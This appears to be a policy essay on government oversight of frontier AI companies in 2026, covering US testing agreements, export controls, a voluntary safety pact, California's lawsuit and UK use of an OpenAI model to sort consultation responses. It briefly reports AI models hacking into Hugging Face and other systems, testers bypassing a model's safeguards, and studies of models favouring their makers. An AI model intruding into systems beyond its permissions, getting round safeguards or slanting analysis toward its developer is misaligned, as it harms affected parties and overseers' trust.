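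On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration had renamed from the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover research and the evaluation of models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can be done in classified settings. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

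CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the administration's AI policy. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). None of the five texts appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company must submit every important model, how long CAISI gets with each one, or what happens if it finds something dangerous. NIST describes the improvements that follow testing as voluntary, so the companies presumably decide what to fix.

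CAISI's own position has been unstable. Officials reportedly pushed out its first choice of director in 2026, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that CAISI's budget in July was $15 million, and that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated it needed $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the administration's AI plan.

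According to Mahasenan's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026), the White House told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security. By November the administration had renamed the centre again, this time with "Super Intelligence" in the title, and had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) noted that this raised concerns about the centre's independence. Like Britain's AISI, which mainly has to worry about annoying the companies that give it access, CAISI depends on companies' goodwill, but it also has to worry about politics. Without published reports, outsiders could not easily tell whether either concern had affected a finding.

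### A review process with unpublished rules

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that added a second arrangement to the testing agreements. It told several departments to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out what a developer would be able to do:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
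2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose which partners get early access.

Under the order, the 30-day period in step 2 ends when the company releases the model to trusted partners, although press reports often say it ends at public release. The partner release usually comes first, so the government would be among the first outsiders to see the model. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company that offered three days would still be within the framework. The order also rules out using this process to create any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

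A May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had been due to sign the order on 21 May in front of the companies' leaders. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), a few last-minute phone calls stopped him, even though the draft already disclaimed any mandatory authority.

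The White House said it finished the framework on time, and on 4 August it went through the current draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration also had not identified which models the framework would likely cover or said when testing would begin. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

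There is a decent argument for keeping part of this secret, because a detailed benchmark of hacking ability would help attackers to measure and improve their own systems. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and once advised the White House on AI, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark. But he told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". This seems right, since knowing how many days the NSA has to decide, or whether a company can appeal, would not help an attacker.

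Semafor published a more relaxed view, that the administration was hiding little because the framework hardly existed yet. That may be true, and The Daily Signal's sources also described the framework as evolving. But a rough draft would be even less useful to attackers than a finished one, so the framework's early stage explains the secrecy but doesn't really justify it.

The secrecy also affects competition. Only participating companies get to see the details, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. This lets them plan releases around rules that outside rivals can't see. Smaller labs objected within days, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. By September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is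 an incumbent advantage*, noted that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Forlini's sources said a variety of smaller companies attended the August meeting, so the divide is not simply between large and small companies. Open-source developers have the strongest complaint, because the administration was considering extending the framework to their models too.

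### Pressure on the companies

The federal government also buys products from AI companies. The offer of Gemini to federal agencies for $0.47 each specifies a product, a price and an end date, and an agency that accepts it can insist on getting what it ordered, whereas a testing memorandum gives CAISI no comparable right. A sale also raises the question of what the customer may do with the product, and Anthropic's worst dispute with the government began over that question.

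Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces lawfully use what they buy. In March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. This label lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its systems and its contractors' military work, and officials normally use it against companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The stated reason was national security, but *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) traces the designation to the refusal. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, but this evidently did not stop another part of the government from acting against the company.

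The second dispute was about who could use Anthropic's models. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 companies a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When it wanted to raise the number to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to everyone. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known time the United States had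 used export controls in this way. The department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the order was justified. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the technique exposed none of the more dangerous abilities. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* contradicts Anthropic's account, reporting that Amazon and five other testers had unlocked the model's full cyberattack abilities. Anthropic has published more evidence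 than the administration. It wrote that CAISI's researchers found its safeguards extremely strong, but CAISI's own report, if there is one, is not public.

The testing agreements gave officials a way to find weaknesses, but part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass had to be before the government acted. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared standard might have prevented the export controls.

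Anthropic made large concessions when the controls ended. It promised designated agencies expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside the government's evaluators. It also promised to notify officials of significant bypasses of those safeguards, share threat intelligence with them before publishing it, and set aside computing power for government tests. These commitments are more specific than anything on testing in the British memoranda, but they remain voluntary. Anthropic itself argued for strong regulation that would make such rules law and apply them equally to all frontier developers.

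OpenAI got similar treatment with less publicity. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, officials asked the company on 26 June to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called with a warning, but there was no formal order. Altman later called the negotiations "a very productive process", though he had an incentive to speak well of them because he had just seen what happened to a competitor.

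Officials have described their role inconsistently. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model. But Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In July two people told CNBC that the government was now dictating which organisations could have early access to new models from both companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the White House called participation voluntary. The executive order describes choosing partners as a joint decision. If CNBC's sources are right, the government can in practice block an organisation's early access.

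All this is strong evidence that governments influence companies as well as the reverse. An agency with export powers can take a product off the market in an evening, while Britain's AISI has no comparable power. But being able to frighten a company doesn't make an agency's oversight competent. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. Chilson complained that labs couldn't tell when the government might next act against them, or why.

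Pressure without written rules also rewards companies that stay on good terms with officials. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that some large companies were proposing ideas for the safety measures in August partly to keep receiving federal contracts. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) gave the administration's susceptibility to outside interests as one reason to distrust federal oversight. The White House cut off Fable 5 in June, but in May it had abandoned a signing ceremony after a few phone calls, so neither episode alone gives a fair picture of its conduct.

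### The Joint Commitment

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed three intrusions by its own models. On 30 September, after a meeting with Trump, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

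Duball describes the commitment's four points in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some dates with a White House task force in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Point | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
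|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Oversight staff | To give staff enough authority to stop models hacking into systems | A team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside assessment | To have a third party evaluate it | An auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
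| Board review | To have an independent board committee review progress | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". "Morally binding" has no legal meaning, and the White House announced no penalty for breaking the agreement, though other laws might provide one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could face serious legal trouble. A signatory that hired an auditor but ignored the findings would be at much less legal risk. Duball noted that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors.

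Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. His argument gained support that week when The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company had not acted on them properly. The second point is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but the commitment lets the company decide how much authority its staff have.

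Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the agreement as "a start". The December dates support him to some extent, because outsiders will soon be able to check whether six companies have hired auditors. Checking the quality of the audits will be harder. Auditors have no deadline for finishing, and each company hires its own. The terms of the auditors' contracts matter more after October's report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside reviewers publish.

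The commitment may also make a law less likely. If ministers or presidents can point to an auditor at every large company, the lack of a law will seem less serious than it is. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. Duball calls the pact a stopgap until Congress acts.

### California as partner and plaintiff

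*Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes California's June 2026 partnership with Anthropic as the latest step in Governor Gavin Newsom's effort to make the state a testing ground for AI in government. Newsom chose Anthropic while the company was in a dispute with the federal government. "Partnership" is a political term that could describe a memorandum, a purchase or both. The difference matters for enforcement, because a state that has only agreed to explore uses can withdraw freely, while one that relies on Claude in its daily work would have to consider how a dispute might affect its services.

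Five months later, on 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A legal advocacy group and a law firm had earlier filed a separate class action over the same attack. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unauthorised computer access and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

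The partnership and the suit show that a state government can work closely with one frontier AI company while suing another, but not that California would sue the company it works with. There is no sign that the partnership influenced the case, though a cynic could say that suing Anthropic's main rival did the state's new partner no harm.

The suit is better evidence than it seems, because California also had ties to OpenAI. California State University, a public system, has provided ChatGPT to its more than 460,000 students since 2025. In October of that year, the state's attorney general signed a memorandum with OpenAI, agreeing not to oppose the company's restructuring, and OpenAI accepted conditions, including some on safety. Neither arrangement stopped the state from suing. The university's use of ChatGPT is a weak test of whether such ties deter a suit, though, because its administrators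 have no say in the attorney general's decisions.

That separation probably explains much of this. California's attorney general, who normally brings the state's lawsuits, is elected separately and does not work for the governor, who announces its AI partnerships. Britain's ministers belong to one government, and until July 2026 a single department signed the memoranda, promoted AI and advised on whether to regulate it. California also has a law to enforce, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

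The attack on Hugging Face was also a very easy case to bring politically, because OpenAI had admitted it, the victim was another company, and the story had been in the news for months. A penalty against Anthropic for a late incident report would be much better evidence that California is independent of its supplier. California has imposed no such penalty so far, but that may be because Anthropic has complied.

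## Policy analysis on a model made by a firm under oversight

Governments use AI companies' models in policy work as well as in public services. The main British example is Consult, the i.AI tool that sorts public responses to government consultations. When DSIT announced its memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025, the UK government said that Consult used the company's GPT-4o model. DSIT was therefore advising ministers on whether to regulate OpenAI while offering other departments an OpenAI model to sort consultation responses.

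The model's output could favour the company that made it. Officials who depend on the model could hesitate to act against the company. The company could also learn what the government is considering before its rivals or the public do.

### How Consult sorts responses

British departments run 500 to 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials traditionally read some responses to find common themes, then read all of them and count how often each theme appears. Departments often pay consultants up to £100,000 per consultation to do this, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

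Consult does the same job by sending a series of prompts to a language model. GDS set out the steps in the tool's official transparency record, published in May 2025:

1. The model adds background about the policy to each consultation question, so that the question makes sense on its own.
2. It labels each written response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It works through the responses in batches, grouped by those labels, and lists the topics in each batch.
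4. It merges similar topics into a much shorter list.
5. It rewords the topics to remove language that implies support or opposition.
6. It assigns each response to the topics it covers, which may be none or several, and gives a reason.

Before the last stage, in which the model assigns responses to themes, the officials running the consultation review the list of themes and can add, edit or remove any of them. A dashboard then shows how often each theme appeared. Officials can open the original responses from the dashboard, and they write the consultation report themselves.

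The model groups responses by stance before it looks for topics in each batch, so a mistake about whether someone supports the proposal affects the later steps. The neutral wording of themes can also hide disagreement. In a consultation on AI safety rules, for example, a theme called "cost of compliance" could include people who think the rules would ruin small companies and people who think large ones can easily afford them. A minister would learn little about the balance of opinion from a count of that theme.

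Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing (the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*). The Incubator for AI (i.AI) has published the tool's underlying code as a free software package, *ThemeFinder*. In the package's description, i.AI still advises against using it for critical work.

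Consult may well no longer run on GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, but the government does not appear to have named the model publicly since July 2025. ThemeFinder also works with Google's and Anthropic's models and with open ones such as Llama and Mistral, although i.AI's instructions still use GPT-4o as the example. Outsiders therefore can't be sure which company's interests to worry about. In the transparency record, GDS answered "No" when asked whether an external supplier was involved, presumably because i.AI built the tool itself, but it named GPT-4o and Microsoft's Azure cloud service further down.

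### How well Consult matches people

i.AI mostly reports agreement as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score combines the share of Consult's themes that a reviewer accepts with the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. Suppose a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and Consult assigns only A. All of Consult's themes are right, but it found only half of the reviewer's, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. i.AI calculates a score for each response and averages them.

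| Evaluation | Sample | Consult compared with people | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early test, completed November 2024 | 200 responses to each of three questions | Matched 62% of a senior adviser's themes | Matched each other on 62%, and the senior adviser on 70–73% |
| Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures | About 2,000 responses | F1 of 0.76 | No comparison |
| Independent Water Commission | A sample from more than 50,000 responses | F1 of 0.79 and 0.82 with two groups | F1 of 0.74 |
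| Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) | 70,738 responses checked once, 17,000 checked twice | F1 of 0.816 | F1 of 0.710 |

Consult is fast and cheap. In the early test, it took three minutes to do what took people six hours, at a 400th of the cost. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, it sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

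The claim that Consult is at least as accurate as people is harder to assess. The DWP evaluation, on proposed changes to disability benefits, provides the most evidence. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 reviewers checked responses for which Consult had already ticked the themes, and changed the ticks where they disagreed. Consult's score therefore measures how much of its labelling reviewers left unchanged. They made no changes to 73% of responses, and the median check took 19 seconds. Some of this agreement will be genuine, but people who see a plausible answer first are more likely to accept it.

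When two reviewers checked the same response, they ended up with identical themes 65% of the time, and i.AI concluded that Consult was closer to people than people were to each other. But both reviewers had started from Consult's answer, so a change by either could make their lists differ, whereas only one reviewer's changes could make that reviewer's list differ from Consult's. This design tends to favour Consult even if its answers are mediocre. The figures for agreement between reviewers and agreement with Consult also come from different samples, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between the two.

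i.AI did publish a comparison on the same sample for one subset, responses from a campaign website. Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 with the two reviewers, slightly below their score of 0.48 with each other. In the next phase, with a single reviewer, Consult's score rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI took this as a sign that the tool matches and may surpass people. A jump that large more likely means that something else changed between the phases, such as the themes or how the reviewers approached the task.

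In a similar comparison, the government's announcement about the water review said that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The first figure is easier to reach because it counts agreement with either group.

Two evaluations suggest that Consult works fairly well. In the DWP evaluation, reviewers' changes moved the common themes by only half a place in the rankings on average, and none by more than three places. Reviewers found that a response raised a point missing from the list of themes in just 4.5% of cases. PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) reports that officials in the Scottish trial also read all 2,000 responses themselves, and found that any differences between their results and Consult's had a negligible effect on the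 ranking of themes. But the DWP rankings left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, and in a technical consultation the most important objection may come from a handful of experts.

For a dispute about conflicts of interest, the main gap is that i.AI did not report whether Consult was equally accurate for supporters and opponents of the proposals. i.AI reported "no evidence of bias", but it had tested only whether the tool performed differently for people with and without a disability. That was a sensible check for a consultation on disability benefits, and the F1 scores were nearly the same (0.819 and 0.815).

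### Why overall accuracy can't reveal a slant

To see why that gap matters, suppose 1,000 people respond to a consultation on AI regulation, and 600 of them criticise the government's proposal. Two tools sort the responses into "critical" and "other".

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical responses misread as other | 10% (60 responses) | 4% (24 responses) |
| Other responses misread as critical | 4% (16 responses) | 13% (52 responses) |
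| Total mistakes | 76 | 76 |
| Overall accuracy | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Share reported as critical | 55.6% | 62.8% |

The true number of critical responses is 600. Tool A misses 60 of them and wrongly adds 16, so it reports 556. Tool B misses 24 and wrongly adds 52, so it reports 628. Each tool makes 76 mistakes, so they are equally accurate. But the mistakes don't fully cancel out, so Tool A understates the criticism, Tool B exaggerates it, and their results differ by more than seven percentage points.

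In a close consultation, the slant could reverse the result. If 52% of responses were critical, Tool A would report 48.7%, and a minister could announce in good faith that most respondents had not objected.

Accuracy does limit how large a slant can be, since a tool that misreads 7.6% of responses cannot shift the reported share by more than 7.6 points. The limit for Consult may be higher, because in the early test it agreed with the senior adviser about 85% of the time on whether a response was for or against a proposal, which would allow a shift of up to 15 points. The real shift was probably much smaller, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, and the human reviewers were no more accurate than Consult. But GDS did not report how many mistakes went each way.

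DWP's reviewers added 19,047 themes to Consult's answers and removed 6,498, so by their judgement Consult misses a theme about three times as often as it wrongly includes one. If the missing themes came mainly from one side of the debate, that side's arguments would look less common than they were.

Equal error rates would not fully solve this. A tool that misread 7.6% of responses on both sides would report 58.5% as critical, because there are more critical responses to lose. The remedy is to know both rates and correct for them. For Tool A, an analyst subtracts the 4% error rate for other responses from the reported 55.6%, then divides the result by one minus the two error rates:

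(0.556 − 0.04) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.04) = 0.60

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires the false positive and false negative rates separately, so an overall accuracy figure is not enough.

### Do models favour their makers?

A model could come to favor its developer because the company trained it to promote the company's products, or because its training data included a lot of the company's publicity. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that such preferences exist in at least some settings.

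In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral for manipulative behaviour, using 660 prompts in six categories. One category was brand bias, and they concluded that some of the models favoured their own developer's products.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji studied the question more directly in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), with about 20,000 queries to four widely used models. In word-association tasks, the models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than competitors'. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the models through an API, which lets other software send prompts directly to a model. Models used this way often failed to identify themselves. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's, its preference switched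 to the competitor. The effect also appeared in more practical tasks, such as assessing job candidates and proposals for security software.

This finding is fairly reassuring about Consult, which uses its model through an API. The example prompt in ThemeFinder tells the model that it is a tool for analysing survey responses and does not mention a company. But if an engineer added a line telling the model that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, the preference might return, and nobody would notice from the overall F1 score.

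Neither experiment tested the sorting of consultation responses. Deciding whether a paragraph mentions copyright licensing leaves less room for a model's preferences than choosing between two products, but that can still be enough for a slant. Tool A's error rates differ by only six percentage points, a gap few officials would notice by reading a sample.

A model's analysis could also be skewed without any favouritism. A trade body's lawyers write clear paragraphs that answer the question, while members of the public may be angry, sarcastic or brief. If the lawyers' responses are easier to classify, the model will misclassify more of the public's. On an AI policy that the industry supports and the public opposes, these errors would help the model's maker, as deliberate bias would. This seems a more likely problem for Consult than favouritism towards OpenAI, and officials could test for both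 in the same way.

The innovation charity Nesta asked 144 people about Consult after they had discussed how it worked, and 67% agreed that it would benefit consultations. One participant quoted in Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* thought the government had not done enough about risks including manipulation of the model, but would still have used the tool.

### Dependence on the supplier

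Officials could become reluctant to act against OpenAI if losing its model would disrupt their work. This risk is currently small for Consult because the government owns the tool, has published its code and can run it on several companies' models. The water analysis cost £240, so Consult can hardly bring OpenAI much revenue or leverage.

Replacing the model would still take some work, because GPT-4o's F1 score does not apply to another model and i.AI would have to repeat its evaluations. A department halfway through a large consultation would not want to wait for this. The pressure to keep the current model will also grow if Consult becomes the normal way to analyse consultations and departments no longer have the staff who used to do it. The government estimates that the traditional method takes 75,000 days of officials' time a year, and it will presumably use that time for other work.

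Abolishing DSIT may have helped by accident, because the team that maintains Consult is no longer in the department that leads on AI policy. But ministers in both departments still answer to the same prime minister.

At its peak, 5,330 officials used Redbox, a tool built by the UK government's i.AI team that summarised documents and drafted briefings. The government stopped developing it after technology companies began to offer similar assistants, such as Microsoft Copilot, often as part of software deals that departments already had. The switch was probably good value, but it meant that suppliers chose the model, which the government could do with Redbox. An official who drafts advice on AI regulation in Copilot depends on a supplier more directly than one who reads a Consult dashboard.

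There is no public evidence that dependence on Consult has softened any decision about OpenAI. Such evidence would be hard to find, because an official who decides not to propose a rule rarely writes down why. AISI's need for access to unreleased models gives the companies much more leverage over the British government than Consult does.

### What the supplier could learn

GDS says that Microsoft and OpenAI can neither see the consultation data that Consult sends to the model nor use it for training. Microsoft's standard terms for this service have allowed its staff to review prompts that its software flags as abusive, so GDS may have an exemption or may have simplified slightly. Either way, the data seems well protected.

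The content is also less secret than most policy work. The questions are public, and departments often publish the responses or a summary. If an AI company somehow saw the responses early, it would learn its critics' arguments and the strength of the opposition, which would help its lobbying but not reveal what ministers planned to do.

The risk is greater when officials use a model to draft policy, because their prompts might contain unpublished options, legal advice or the lowest fine a minister would accept. A contract that only bars training on such text would not stop the company from storing or reading it. Departments also need terms on storage and staff access, and a way to verify that the company follows them. Technical protection does not cover what the company's engineers hear while they help officials use the product.

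### The copyright consultation

The British consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, would have been the hardest test for Consult. The government proposed to let developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. OpenAI and its competitors had a direct financial stake in the outcome, and some developers responded to the consultation.

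The government did not use Consult or any other AI tool to analyse the responses. In July 2025 a spokesperson said AI might not be used because officials felt it might not be appropriate (Hersey, 2025, *Sifting replies to UK consultation on AI and copyright*). By December the government had promised that a human would read and analyse every response without AI or other automated tools, according to DSIT's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). The Intellectual Property Office assembled about 80 officials, who handled 11,520 responses, an average of about 144 each.

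Of the people who answered the UK government's online survey, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in all cases, and only 3% supported the opt-out that ministers preferred. Another 7% wanted no change, and 0.5% wanted a broad exception for developers with no opt-out. In the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers dropped their preference for the opt-out.

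A biased tool would not have changed those headline figures, since the 85-point gap is far too large and respondents presumably chose their preferred option from a list. Bias could more easily have affected the analysis of the written answers, which officials used to find out which policies people supported together, such as licensing and more transparency about training data. Over 3,000 responses used campaign templates, and many of those came from the creative industries. Consult's weakest published scores were for responses from a campaign website, so if it was also less accurate on these templates, most of its mistakes would have affected the developers' opponents.

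Keeping AI out also protected the result politically. If analysis by an OpenAI model had shown strong support for the developers' position, few musicians or authors would have believed it, even if it was right. However, the government's promise covered only one consultation, and it published no general principle, so officials could use Consult for the next one on AI.

The OECD's database of AI policies describes another government's compromise. In a project that was probably Australian, officials used AI tools to help review responses to a consultation on regulating AI in high-risk settings, but people still read and checked every response. This keeps most of the protection of human review but saves less time than relying on the tools alone, and reviewers who see the tool's summary first may be influenced by it.

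### Gemini and the US Department of Transportation

The model has a much larger role in the American case. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use a version of Google's Gemini to draft regulations. According to notes of a meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that the department wanted "good enough" rules and did not need perfect or even very good ones.

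Zerzan wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. Undark (2026), which republished the report, quoted him as saying that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes to produce. According to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), officials apparently believed that AI could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. Some of the department's staff were alarmed because its rules cover matters such as aircraft safety, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals.

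The department also oversees Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and can require recalls. In June 2026 the department proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). The department planned to draft rules with Google's model while it was writing rules for an industry in which Waymo is a leader.

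The conflict of interest is real, but no public evidence shows that Gemini drafted the brake pedal proposal or any other rule on self-driving cars. The proposal also fits what the administration already wanted. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promises to "cut red tape" for automated vehicles. Google's sister company Waymo may not be the main beneficiary, since it has mostly used cars with ordinary controls, while Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have designed vehicles without pedals.

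Slant would be harder to detect in a draft than in a count of themes. An analyst can compare Consult's answer with a person's and mark it right or wrong, but a draft regulation contains hundreds of choices about definitions, thresholds, exemptions and which alternatives to discuss, and most have no single correct answer. If Gemini suggested that companies report crashes within ten days rather than five, an official might accept it as a reasonable default. Someone would have to draft the same rule with several models and compare the results to find out whether Gemini's choices systematically favored Google.

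The department also depends more heavily on its supplier than Consult's users do. *Experimental to operational*, a Government Executive brief sponsored by Google, reports that in 2025 the department began moving more than 60,000 employees to Google Workspace, the company's email and document software. A few engineers can change the model behind a sorting tool, but moving a whole department's email and files again would take years. Officials considering a penalty for Waymo will know that their department relies on Google for its email.

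American law provides a partial safeguard, because agencies must consider public comments and give reasons for their rules, and courts can strike down a rule if those reasons are inadequate. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned NHTSA's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not adequately explained it. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. An official who didn't choose a threshold will struggle to tell a judge why the department chose it. But a model can also write persuasive reasons for whatever it has drafted, so a court might not notice that the official didn't make the choice.

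### Does the defence hold?

Supporters of these tools can argue that people review the output, that the tasks are narrow, and that the government can replace the model. All three arguments are somewhat persuasive for Consult, and less so for rule-drafting.

Human review is the weakest of these safeguards in practice. The experts who checked the water analysis spent 22 hours on more than 50,000 responses, or less than two seconds each, so they can only have checked a sample. At DWP's median pace of 19 seconds, a full check would have taken more than 260 hours. The Independent Water Commission did protect the most important evidence, since its team also read the responses from stakeholders in detail. Its *Interim summary of responses* describes an evaluation of the tool on themes and sentiment before the team relied on it. But checking a sample catches obvious mistakes and can't detect a modest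 slant unless the reviewers record which side each mistake affects.

The argument about narrow tasks is better. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to study 2,664 public comments on American AI policy, a subject on which both companies have lobbied. Claude identified what kind of source a comment cited, such as a research article or a news report. The researchers kept only the half of its answers marked as high confidence and coded the rest by hand. They checked 623 of the answers they had kept and found 620 correct, so a slant could have affected very few of them.

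Themes are more subjective than types of source, so Consult can't be expected to be that accurate. Even when a tool gives no advice, its designers have to decide how it presents results. The British housing ministry's digital team has tested a similar tool on responses to councils' local plans. According to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), some early reports did not distinguish issues that many people had raised from issues that few had. The team corrected this, but a councillor who read one of those reports could have given a minor complaint the same weight as a major one.

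Being able to replace the model protects against dependence, but it protects less against bias, because i.AI's current tests would not give it a reason to replace the model.

The most useful remedy, and probably the cheapest, is for i.AI to publish Consult's error rates separately for supporters and opponents of a proposal. People would read a sample of responses without seeing Consult's answers, record whether each one supports the proposal, and assign the themes themselves. About 500 responses from each side would be enough to detect a difference as large as Tool A's. i.AI has already organised reviews of more than 87,000 responses, so it could manage 1,000.

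At least two people should read each response in the test, because some responses are ambiguous and the reviewers may have views of their own. The results would apply only to the consultation and model tested. A low error rate on disability benefits would be weak evidence of a low error rate on AI policy, where the model's maker has a stake. i.AI should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the subject is sensitive.

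i.AI could run the same responses through a model from another company and have people review the ones on which the models disagree. Running the second model would cost little, since even the water analysis cost only £240. This would work well for checking whether an OpenAI model favoured OpenAI over Google, for example in a consultation on competition between AI companies.

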